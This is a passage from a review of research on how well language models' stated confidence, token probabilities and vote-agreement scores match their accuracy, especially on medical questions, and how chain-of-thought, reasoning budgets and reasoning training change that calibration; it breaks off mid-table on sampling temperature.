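A model also generates its stated confidence as text, usually after the answer. In Byun and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a percentage. One-sided reasoning should make a high percentage more likely, for the same reason that it makes one option letter more likely.

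Reasoning can also lower the confidence a model states. The model may write that an image is blurred or that a second diagnosis fits almost as well, but still have to choose one answer. The token probability of the answer letter may then be close to 1, while the stated percentage reflects those doubts. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* found that token probability only partly explained stated confidence, so a result for one measure may not hold for the other.

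In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length stated better-calibrated confidence as their reasoning went on. These models explored alternatives and went back over earlier steps. Models without this training showed no such trend, but their calibration improved when examples guided them to reason in the same way.

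Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the prompt even when performance barely changes. In *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, Jeon and Lee (2025) had Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B check reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. For each of 572 pairs of a paper and a checklist item, the model had to find the relevant sentences and state its confidence. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, another told the model to act as an auditor, and a third supplied worked examples.

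| Model | Step-by-step | Auditor role | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90.0 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 80.9 | 74.8 | 94.1 |

Compared with the step-by-step prompt, worked examples lowered the general model's mean confidence by 20 percentage points and raised the medical model's by 13. Jeon and Lee report no meaningful difference in performance between the prompts.

The study cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on confidence, because all three prompts required a written rationale and none asked for a direct answer. Its ECEs were very high, at 0.777 for Gemma and 0.742 for MedGemma, but they aren't comparable with ECEs based on right and wrong answers. Jeon and Lee compared confidence with an F1 score for the overlap between the model's sentences and those chosen by experts, under a strict similarity threshold. A model that picked a different but reasonable sentence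 could score zero, and the mean F1 scores were only 0.062 and 0.089.

### The baseline without reasoning

How much chain-of-thought prompting can improve or worsen a model's confidence depends on how good that confidence was before. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues measured two sources of confidence on the same direct answers. They gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and asked for a letter, then a confidence from 0 to 100. They also recorded the letter's token probability, without rescaling it across the options.

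Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model, and token probability with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87. The paper's detailed results differ from these summary figures by up to 0.02. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.73 for token probability. Stated confidence did badly partly because the models gave nearly every answer a confidence above 80, usually a multiple of five. Many right and wrong answers therefore had the same confidence, and ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

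Token probabilities ranked answers better but were still overconfident. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter a probability above 0.91, it was right 78% of the time, so those probabilities were on average at least 13 points too high. Below that threshold, it was right 45% of the time. The ranking is useful, and getting it doesn't require the model to reason before answering.

Bentegeac and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought, but their results suggest that it could harm the ranking from token probability more than the ranking from small models' stated confidence. Token probability already ranks answers usefully, whereas the stated confidence of small models ranks them so close to chance that it can hardly get worse.

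### Stated confidence on medical images

Byun and colleagues made the most detailed medical comparison of prompts. They tested eight general models on 670 yes/no questions and 1,342 open questions about medical images, mostly radiology. The table shows how stated confidence changed when they added chain-of-thought to a prompt that asked for an answer and a percentage. Each cell gives the figure without chain-of-thought, then the figure with it.

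| Model | Yes/no: ECE | Yes/no: AUROC | Open: ECE | Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.200 → 0.302 | 0.559 → 0.596 | 0.414 → 0.447 | 0.590 → 0.684 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.184 → 0.208 | 0.600 → 0.733 | 0.363 → 0.376 | 0.710 → 0.709 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.155 → 0.169 | 0.596 → 0.661 | 0.321 → 0.256 | 0.702 → 0.771 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.190 → 0.314 | 0.599 → 0.590 | 0.421 → 0.488 | 0.543 → 0.597 |
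| InternVL3-8B | 0.169 → 0.194 | 0.522 → 0.570 | 0.353 → 0.347 | 0.614 → 0.610 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.150 → 0.180 | 0.626 → 0.615 | 0.407 → 0.375 | 0.656 → 0.674 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.376 → 0.408 | 0.558 → 0.573 | 0.541 → 0.495 | 0.603 → 0.642 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.247 → 0.324 | 0.580 → 0.582 | 0.556 → 0.456 | 0.613 → 0.642 |

On yes/no questions, chain-of-thought made the ECE worse in all eight models, but the AUROC rose in six of them. The clearest case is Qwen3-VL-8B, whose AUROC went from 0.600 to 0.733 while its ECE went from 0.184 to 0.208. Its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones but matched its actual accuracy slightly less closely. Some of the other AUROC changes, at 0.01 or 0.02 on the whole set, are probably noise. When Byun and colleagues split the questions into five parts, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning had a standard deviation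 of 0.045 between parts.

On open questions, the ECE and the AUROC conflicted less often. Both improved in four models, including all three larger ones. In the two smallest models, the ECE got worse while the AUROC improved.

Byun and colleagues conclude from their three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that chain-of-thought offers little or no calibration benefit. The models' average ECE for stated confidence rose from 0.243 to 0.270 on yes/no questions and fell from 0.419 to 0.406 on open ones. Their average AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.625 on yes/no questions, but most of that gain came from Qwen3-VL-8B.

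The comparison doesn't include the accuracy for each prompt, so it's unclear why the ECE rose on yes/no questions. The models may have stated higher percentages after reasoning, or they may have answered fewer questions correctly. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that asking for an explanation first often lowered accuracy on medical questions.

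Other ways of asking for a percentage were no more dependable in the same three models:

- Warning of a penalty for confident mistakes left the average ECE on yes/no questions almost unchanged, at 0.242, and raised it slightly on open questions, to 0.436.
- Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities lowered the ECE on open questions to 0.356. On yes/no questions it raised the ECE to 0.289 and left the AUROC at 0.501, no better than chance.
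- Asking for the confidence in a second prompt gave the best average AUROC on yes/no questions, 0.649, but an ECE of 0.796 on open ones.
- Asking for a phrase such as "highly likely", which the researchers converted to a number, raised the ECE on yes/no questions to 0.386.

Byun and colleagues also measured the agreement rate with and without chain-of-thought. The effect depended more on model family than on size. On open questions, reasoning improved both the ECE and the AUROC for all three Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.309 and the AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.766. Both measures got worse in the two LLaVA models. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the ECE rose from 0.259 to 0.367 and the AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.628. InternVL3-8B barely changed.

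### Better results in two clinical studies

Two studies of larger models on diagnostic tasks are more favourable to reasoning. Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short case histories of 300 mouth lesions, all diagnosed by biopsy. Each prompt asked for likely diagnoses with probabilities, and the researchers compared the model's first choices with those of two specialists.

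| | First choice correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 49% | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| Chain-of-thought | 55% | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| Self-reflection | 49% | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Specialists | 61% | 0.152 | 0.252 |

In the self-reflection prompt, the model gave a provisional diagnosis, criticised it and then confirmed or changed it. Chain-of-thought had the best Brier score and ECE of the three prompts, but Hassanein and colleagues did not formally test these differences. They did test accuracy and found no significant difference between the prompts.

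A forecaster who gave every case a confidence equal to the average accuracy would get a Brier score of 0.250 at 49% accuracy and 0.248 at 55%. The direct prompt scored worse than this baseline, and chain-of-thought scored only slightly better. The specialists' ECE was about the same as the model's, but their Brier score was far lower, which suggests that they were much better at telling which of their diagnoses were right.

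The result is also weak evidence about written reasoning, because the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason silently and show only its diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Pro is trained to reason before it answers, so it may have done so under the direct prompt too. The statistics are another reason for doubt. Hassanein and colleagues report that chain-of-thought corrected four diagnoses and made two correct ones wrong, a net gain of two. That would be a gain of 6 percentage points in a sample of about 33 cases, but less than 1 point in a sample of 300.

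*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures. Each model estimated how likely it was that each seizure had begun in each of seven brain regions. The researchers knew the correct region because the patients' seizures had stopped after surgery on it. The models of known size all had more than 40 billion parameters.

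Dani and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence were both higher with chain-of-thought prompting than with a plain prompt. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Prompt | Median gain in F1 | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 6.5% | 13.75% |
| Examples with a specialist's reasoning | 9.5% | 21% |
| Voting over five chains | 10.0% | 35.25% |

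Chain-of-thought without examples raised the median F1 by 9.6%, about as much as the specialist's reasoning did. Voting meant choosing, from five replies, the one whose seven likelihoods were closest to the medians across all five, so the confidence still came from a single reply.

The confidence and accuracy columns use different scales, so their increases aren't directly comparable, although confidence appears to have risen about twice as much as accuracy with examples and more than three times as much with voting. Dani and colleagues' confidence score is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the seven likelihoods, not the model's estimated chance of being right. If a model gives one region a likelihood of 0.70 and divides the rest equally among the other six, its confidence score is 0.41. Raising the top likelihood by 0.20, to 0.90, raises the score by 0.33, to 0.74.

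The Brier scores improved too, most with the specialist's reasoning and with voting. This suggests that the extra confidence was at least partly justified, but a Brier score can improve through accuracy alone. Individual models may also differ from the average. GPT-4's F1 score rose only from 52.3% with the plain prompt to 53.4% with voting. If its confidence rose by close to the average amount, it rose more than its accuracy did.

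### Model size, source of confidence and task

The table sorts the comparisons that included a condition without reasoning. A dash marks a measure missing from the study's main results.

| Source of confidence | Task | Models | Calibration after reasoning | Ranking after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | General exams (Fu and colleagues) | Five with 7B to 11B | Worse in all five | – |
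| Token probability | General exams (Fu and colleagues) | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Slightly better in both | – |
| Token probability | General images (Welch and colleagues) | 4B to 32B | – | Worse |
| Stated confidence | Medical images, yes/no (Byun and colleagues) | Five with 2B to 8B | Worse in all five | Better in four |
| Stated confidence | Medical images, yes/no (Byun and colleagues) | Three with 32B to 38B | Worse in all three | Better in two |
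| Stated confidence | Medical images, open (Byun and colleagues) | Five with 2B to 8B | Worse in three | Better in three |
| Stated confidence | Medical images, open (Byun and colleagues) | Three with 32B to 38B | Better in all three | Better in all three |
| Stated probabilities | Mouth lesions (Hassanein and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better, untested | – |
| Stated probabilities | Seizure descriptions (Dani and colleagues) | Eight, mostly 46B to 72B | Better by Brier score | – |

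Reasoning affects ranking differently depending on the source of the confidence. It tends to worsen the ranking by token probability, which was fairly good without it, and to improve the ranking by stated confidence, which was poor. Even after the improvement, most of the small models' AUROCs for stated confidence on medical images were below 0.70, whereas Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.73 on exam questions from the token probability of a direct answer. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to replace that probability with a percentage written after reasoning.

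Model size and task matter more for calibration. All the clear improvements in diagnosis came from large models on tasks that asked for probabilities over several possible diagnoses. Calibration got worse at every model size on yes/no questions about images. The evidence on token probability in small models comes mainly from general questions. But Fu and colleagues found that confidence rose in every MMLU subject, including the medical ones, for nearly all their models, so reasoning very probably raises confidence on medical questions too. None of these comparisons measured token probability before and after reasoning in a small medical model such as MedGemma 4B.

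## Longer reasoning and models trained to reason

The small models in those comparisons reasoned because a prompt asked them to. A larger reasoning budget and reasoning training can also make a model reason more, and they may affect confidence differently from a prompt:

- A chain-of-thought prompt changes only the input. A model without special training usually responds with a short explanation that runs straight to an answer.
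- A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model may write before it answers. Some services accept a number of tokens, others a setting such as low, medium or high effort.
- Reasoning training changes the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with known answers, and a program rewards the attempts that end correctly. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger one wrote.

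The reward in reinforcement learning usually depends only on the answer, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence. Unless the developers also reward calibration, any improvement in calibration is a by-product.

A chain-of-thought prompt adds little when a model has already been trained to reason. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking them to analyse each question step by step didn't change their accuracy or calibration much, presumably because they were already doing so.

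### Larger reasoning budgets

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, and asked it to guess the confidence label, from low to very high, that the panel's scientists had assigned to each. They set a similar task with 1,053 substances and exposures that the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

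On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, a gain of ten correct statements. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when the model reasoned at all.

Meanwhile, the model increasingly overestimated the experts' certainty. Its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% on the climate statements as the budget rose to 384 tokens, and from 15.6% to 35.6% on the cancer classifications as it rose to 320. These budgets are short, so the figures are weak evidence that confidence keeps rising over thousands of tokens.

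"Overconfident" here means the model rated the evidence as stronger than the experts did. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the model how sure it was of its ratings, so the study doesn't measure calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. It is more relevant to a doctor asking how strong the evidence for a treatment is than to one asking whether the model's diagnosis is right.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC prints the confidence level directly after each statement, so the model may simply have looked up the answers.

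Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning can improve calibration at first and then make it worse. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions about subjects such as counting, probability and logic, with four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. After each reply, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. The mean confidence in the table is the sum of the accuracy and the overconfidence gap.

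| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step-by-step solution | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the overconfidence gaps, because the ECE can never be smaller than the gap. The other columns show that the model stated 95 to 99% confidence whatever the prompt, while its accuracy rose by 28 points. The heaviest reasoning therefore halved the gap, which is the opposite of what the paper's subtitle suggests.

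Even this result is tentative. The reasoning budgets were set by prompt wording rather than token limits, and Hiremath and Hiremath could score only 574 of 1,368 responses. A hesitant reply may be less likely to contain a usable number, which would make the model look more confident than it was. They measured only stated confidence, and token probability or the agreement rate might have behaved differently. They tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning.

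Mei and colleagues provide a better test of longer reasoning, running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy barely rose and the ECE got worse.

They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the mean confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and by 2 in Claude between low and high effort.

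Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that models stated higher confidence when their reasoning was shorter. Easy questions probably explain much of this, since they need little reasoning and justify high confidence. The finding doesn't show that a larger reasoning budget would lower confidence on the same question.

### Models trained to reason

The main evidence in favour of reasoning training comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared six reasoning-trained models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary models from the same four families. The reasoning-trained models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The main tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a mistake. Qwen3 has its own figures in a separate test that used verbal confidence labels. In that test,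 turning on thinking mode lowered its ECE on general-knowledge questions from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger reasoning model, R1. Together, their results show how the effect varies with the type of question. Each cell gives the ordinary model's figure, then the distilled model's.

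| Test | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| Graduate-level science | Zeng and colleagues | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| General knowledge (NonambigQA) | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
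| Recent facts (FreshQA) | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

Calibration improved greatly in mathematics and science, where accuracy also rose. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, and the two studies disagree about calibration.

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. The ordinary 32B model declined to answer 2,492 of the factual questions Zeng and colleagues asked, compared with 76 for the distilled model. Zeng and colleagues left unanswered questions out of the ECE, so they judged the distilled model on many questions that the ordinary one had declined. This is still a fault in the distilled model, since a user would have received confident wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

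The effect of reasoning training on calibration also depends on the confidence scale. Yoon and colleagues' main prompt offered ten labelled bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". When they asked for a plain number instead, reasoning training no longer improved the ECE on NonambigQA in three of the four model families, and in the GLM family the ECE rose from 0.217 to 0.306. The AUROC still improved in all four, so confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones even where it was no better calibrated.

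Other comparisons on factual questions found smaller effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between ordinary and reasoning-trained models. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the correlation between Claude's stated confidence and whether it had known the fact beforehand was 0.387 without extended thinking and 0.396 with it.

Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report medical questions separately. The closest substitute is Yoon and colleagues' set of graduate-level questions outside mathematics. The distilled Qwen model's ECE on these questions was 0.245, compared with 0.431 for the ordinary version, so the improvement in calibration extended beyond mathematics. But its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.537 compared with 0.522 for the ordinary version.

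### Large models on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model gave an explanation and an answer, then rated its certainty in the answer from 0 to 100 after a second prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
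| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These ECEs are averages over the specialties, each with only 100 questions. Chance raises every ECE somewhat in samples this small, so the best models may be better calibrated than the table shows. The mean ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

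GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models, had the worst ECE. It differs from the newer models in many other ways, and Boie and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning, so the study can't show that reasoning training caused the difference in calibration.

In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (October 2026) tested two of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models on 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish residency examination, in Spanish and English. GPT-6 Luna answered 97.7% correctly in both languages. Its mean confidence was 92.8% in Spanish and 91.4% in English, so it was slightly underconfident, with ECEs of 0.049 and 0.062. It had little room to be overconfident, since even 100% confidence in every answer would have exceeded its accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

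Madrid-García and colleagues ran the model through a service that returns a probability for each option without generating any text, so Luna's result isn't evidence about reasoning. The relevant comparison is between GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning effort and the same model with none. Sol missed only one examination question either way, but the researchers also tested it on harder case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The table covers the 52 cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the candidates.

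| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 76.9% | 0.814 | 0.074 | 0.872 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 75.0% | 0.748 | 0.071 | 0.782 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.5% | 0.703 | 0.113 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 4 12B, thinking off | 40.4% | 0.667 | 0.313 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 30.8% | 0.609 | 0.301 | 0.570 |

With reasoning, Sol answered one more question correctly, and its mean confidence rose by 6.6 percentage points. Its overconfidence gap grew from almost zero to 0.044, while its AUROC rose by 0.09. The margins of error for the AUROCs overlap widely, but if the difference is real, reasoning made Sol's confidence more useful for choosing which answers to accept. Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 23 answers with reasoning and 15 without, and all of them were correct.

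### Why small models may not benefit

High accuracy can give a model a low ECE even if its stated confidence is uninformative. A model that states 95% confidence every time has an ECE of about 0.04 if it answers 91% of questions correctly, as GPT-5 did on MedMCQA, and 0.39 if it answers 56% correctly, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Mariya's study. Mei and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE across their test sets in all four models, and in Gemini it was −1.

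Qwen3-8B's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Its mean confidence was about 0.62 on the rheumatology examination, where the model was right 64 to 68% of the time, and 0.61 on the case descriptions, where it was right 31% of the time. The near match between confidence and accuracy on the examination was therefore largely a coincidence, and the AUROC there was only 0.57 to 0.61.

Small models can still produce good rankings. Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft built from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, returns option probabilities directly. Its AUROC on the case descriptions was 0.811, but it answered only 40.4% correctly and had an overconfidence gap of 0.327. Llama 3.1 8B's direct token probabilities showed the same pattern.

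Madrid-García and colleagues didn't run Qwen3-8B or Gemma with thinking on, so their study can't show whether reasoning would have helped. Evidence from other subjects suggests caution in assuming that it would have. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning-trained models grew with size. In Zeng and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models, distillation raised the ECE from 0.625 to 0.719 on SimpleQA and from 0.436 to 0.523 on FreshQA, and further reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.705 and 0.514. DeepSeek's much larger R1, by contrast, had a lower ECE than the company's ordinary model on both tests.

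### Self-checking or self-persuasion

Long reasoning may be a form of self-checking, in which the model writes down rival answers, tests them and ends with a confidence that reflects how well its answer held up. It may instead be a form of self-persuasion, in which an early guess shapes the text that follows, and the growing body of supporting text raises the model's confidence without making the answer more likely to be right.

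Hiremath and Hiremath propose a simple mathematical model of self-persuasion. The language model samples a first hypothesis, every later token depends on it, and confidence grows with the share of tokens that support it. They assume that whether the answer is right depends only on this first hypothesis, though they acknowledge that real models sometimes revise their first guess. The assumption is too strong, because Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74% with more reasoning.

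Yoon and colleagues tested the role of checking more directly. They had GPT-4.1 remove certain parts of the distilled Qwen model's reasoning on TriviaQA, then had the Qwen model answer and state its confidence based on the edited reasoning.

| Reasoning text | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
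| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking barely changed accuracy but made the ECE slightly worse than with no reasoning. One-sided reasoning produced the overconfidence expected from self-persuasion, and considering alternatives largely prevented it. The amount of text mattered less, since calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning.

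Without the expressions of doubt, the model gave almost every answer either 95% or 65% confidence, which worsened the ECE but raised the AUROC. Part of the good calibration therefore came from hedging that lowered confidence in general but did not help identify the wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws and rate the original answer. This lowered the ECE of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider, with no mention of flaws, slightly raised the average ECE. Even where ECE fell, the copy may not have found real errors. Asking for flaws could lower confidence in every answer, which would reduce the ECE of any overconfident model. The researchers did not report AUROC, which would show whether confidence became better at separating correct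 answers from incorrect ones.

Self-checking probably works best when the model has something to check its answer against. It can redo a calculation, but it can only check a recalled fact against the same memory that produced it. This would explain why reasoning improved calibration more in mathematics and science than on obscure facts. Checking can still help with recall, as it did on TriviaQA, but the distilled Qwen model answered nearly three quarters of those questions correctly. A small medical model that lacks the relevant fact is more likely to produce a longer argument for its first guess.

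## How agreement among sampled answers becomes a confidence score

When a model samples several chains of thought, it starts again each time instead of building on its first guess. If the chains end in different answers, the spread shows uncertainty that the token probability at the end of one chain leaves out. The most common answer becomes the final one, and the share of samples that gave it becomes the confidence score. Voting did little to improve the accuracy of most small models on medical exam questions, but doctors could still use a divided vote to decide which answers to check.

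### Three ways to score a vote

Let p_k be the share of the sampled replies that gave answer k, with p_1 the largest share and p_2 the second largest. Three scores are in common use:

agreement rate = p_1

entropy-based confidence = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p_k log p_k

top-two gap = p_1 − p_2

H, the entropy of the votes, is 0 when all the replies agree and rises to its maximum, log K, when the votes are spread evenly over K answers. The entropy-based score therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for full agreement. The top-two gap is 0 when the two leading answers tie.

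In the invented gout example, B received seven of the ten votes, A two and C one. The agreement rate is 0.70 and the top-two gap is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802. The maximum entropy for four options is log 4 = 1.386, so the entropy-based confidence is 1 − 0.802 / 1.386 = 0.42.

Researchers disagree about what K should be. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, set it to the number of options on offer, as in the calculation above. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, set it to the number of different answers that appeared in the sample. Only three appeared in the gout example, which lowers the score to 0.27. The choice can reverse the order of two questions:

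| Votes | Agreement rate | Entropy-based, K = options | Entropy-based, K = answers seen | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The agreement rate doesn't depend on how the losing votes are divided, so it is the same in all three rows. With K as the number of options, the entropy-based score is highest when the losing votes all go to one rival, because the votes then cover fewer answers. The other version of the entropy-based score and the top-two gap are highest when the losing votes are scattered, because no single rival then gets close to the winner's vote count.

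Only the agreement rate estimates a probability, namely the chance that one more sample would match the most common answer. That can differ from the chance that the answer is right. If each sample independently had a 70% chance of being right, a vote over 40 samples would almost always be right, and an agreement rate of 0.70 would be far too low as a confidence score. If the model repeats the same mistake across samples, the rate will be too high. Whether the rate matches accuracy has to be measured for each model and task.

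### Answers in free text

Option letters are easy to count, but two free-text diagnoses can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping replies by meaning first, as Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. The steps are:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Put replies with the same meaning in one group. A common test is whether each reply implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
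3. Give each group C a probability P(C), either its share of the replies or the summed probability of the replies in it.
4. Calculate −Σ P(C) log P(C) over the groups.

For example, suppose ten replies about a patient with chest pain give "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" three times, "pulmonary embolism" twice and "pneumonia" once. Counting the exact wording gives four answers, an agreement rate of 0.40 and an entropy of 1.28, where lower entropy means higher confidence. The first two answers are the same diagnosis, so grouping by meaning gives a split of seven, two and one, and the entropy falls to 0.80.

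The confidence score depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging type 1 and type 2 diabetes would overstate agreement, and separating "pneumonia" from "bacterial pneumonia" might understate it. Doctors might also disagree about whether two diagnoses are close enough to count as one.

### Why a few samples overstate agreement

The winner of a vote is whichever answer came up most often, partly by luck, so a small sample tends to exaggerate its share. The effect is easiest to see in a model that guesses at random among four options. It is right 25% of the time. Five guesses can come out in 4⁵ = 1,024 equally likely ways:

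| Votes for the winner | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 360 |
| 2 | 600 |

Across the 1,024 possible outcomes, the winning answers receive 20 + 240 + 1,080 + 1,200 = 2,540 votes, an average of 2.48 out of five. The mean agreement rate is therefore 0.50, twice the accuracy. In 41% of cases, a pure guess gets at least three of the five votes and looks like a clear majority.

More samples reduce the bias slowly. The next table gives the average agreement rate for random guessing.

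| Samples | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For a model guessing among four options, the average confidence score is roughly 0.25 + 0.51 / √m when the number of samples m is large. Halving the excess over 0.25 takes about four times as many samples. With 40 samples, the model's average confidence is still about eight percentage points above its expected accuracy of 25%.

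A small sample inflates the confidence score when the model is guessing, but barely does so when the model strongly favours one answer. If each reply has a 90% chance of giving the same answer, that answer is almost always the most common, and its average share of the replies stays close to 0.90. The inflation is a particular problem for small medical models, which guess more often.

For the same five random guesses, the entropy-based score with K = 4 averages 0.27 and the top-two gap averages 0.20. Both scores look well calibrated only because these averages happen to be close to the model's 25% accuracy. With unlimited samples, both would fall to zero while accuracy stayed at 25%.

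### How temperature changes the score

Temperature also changes the agreement rate. At temperature T, the program raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable still. Suppose a model answering directly gives the four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. With many samples, the agreement rate would approach the following values:

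| Temperature | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
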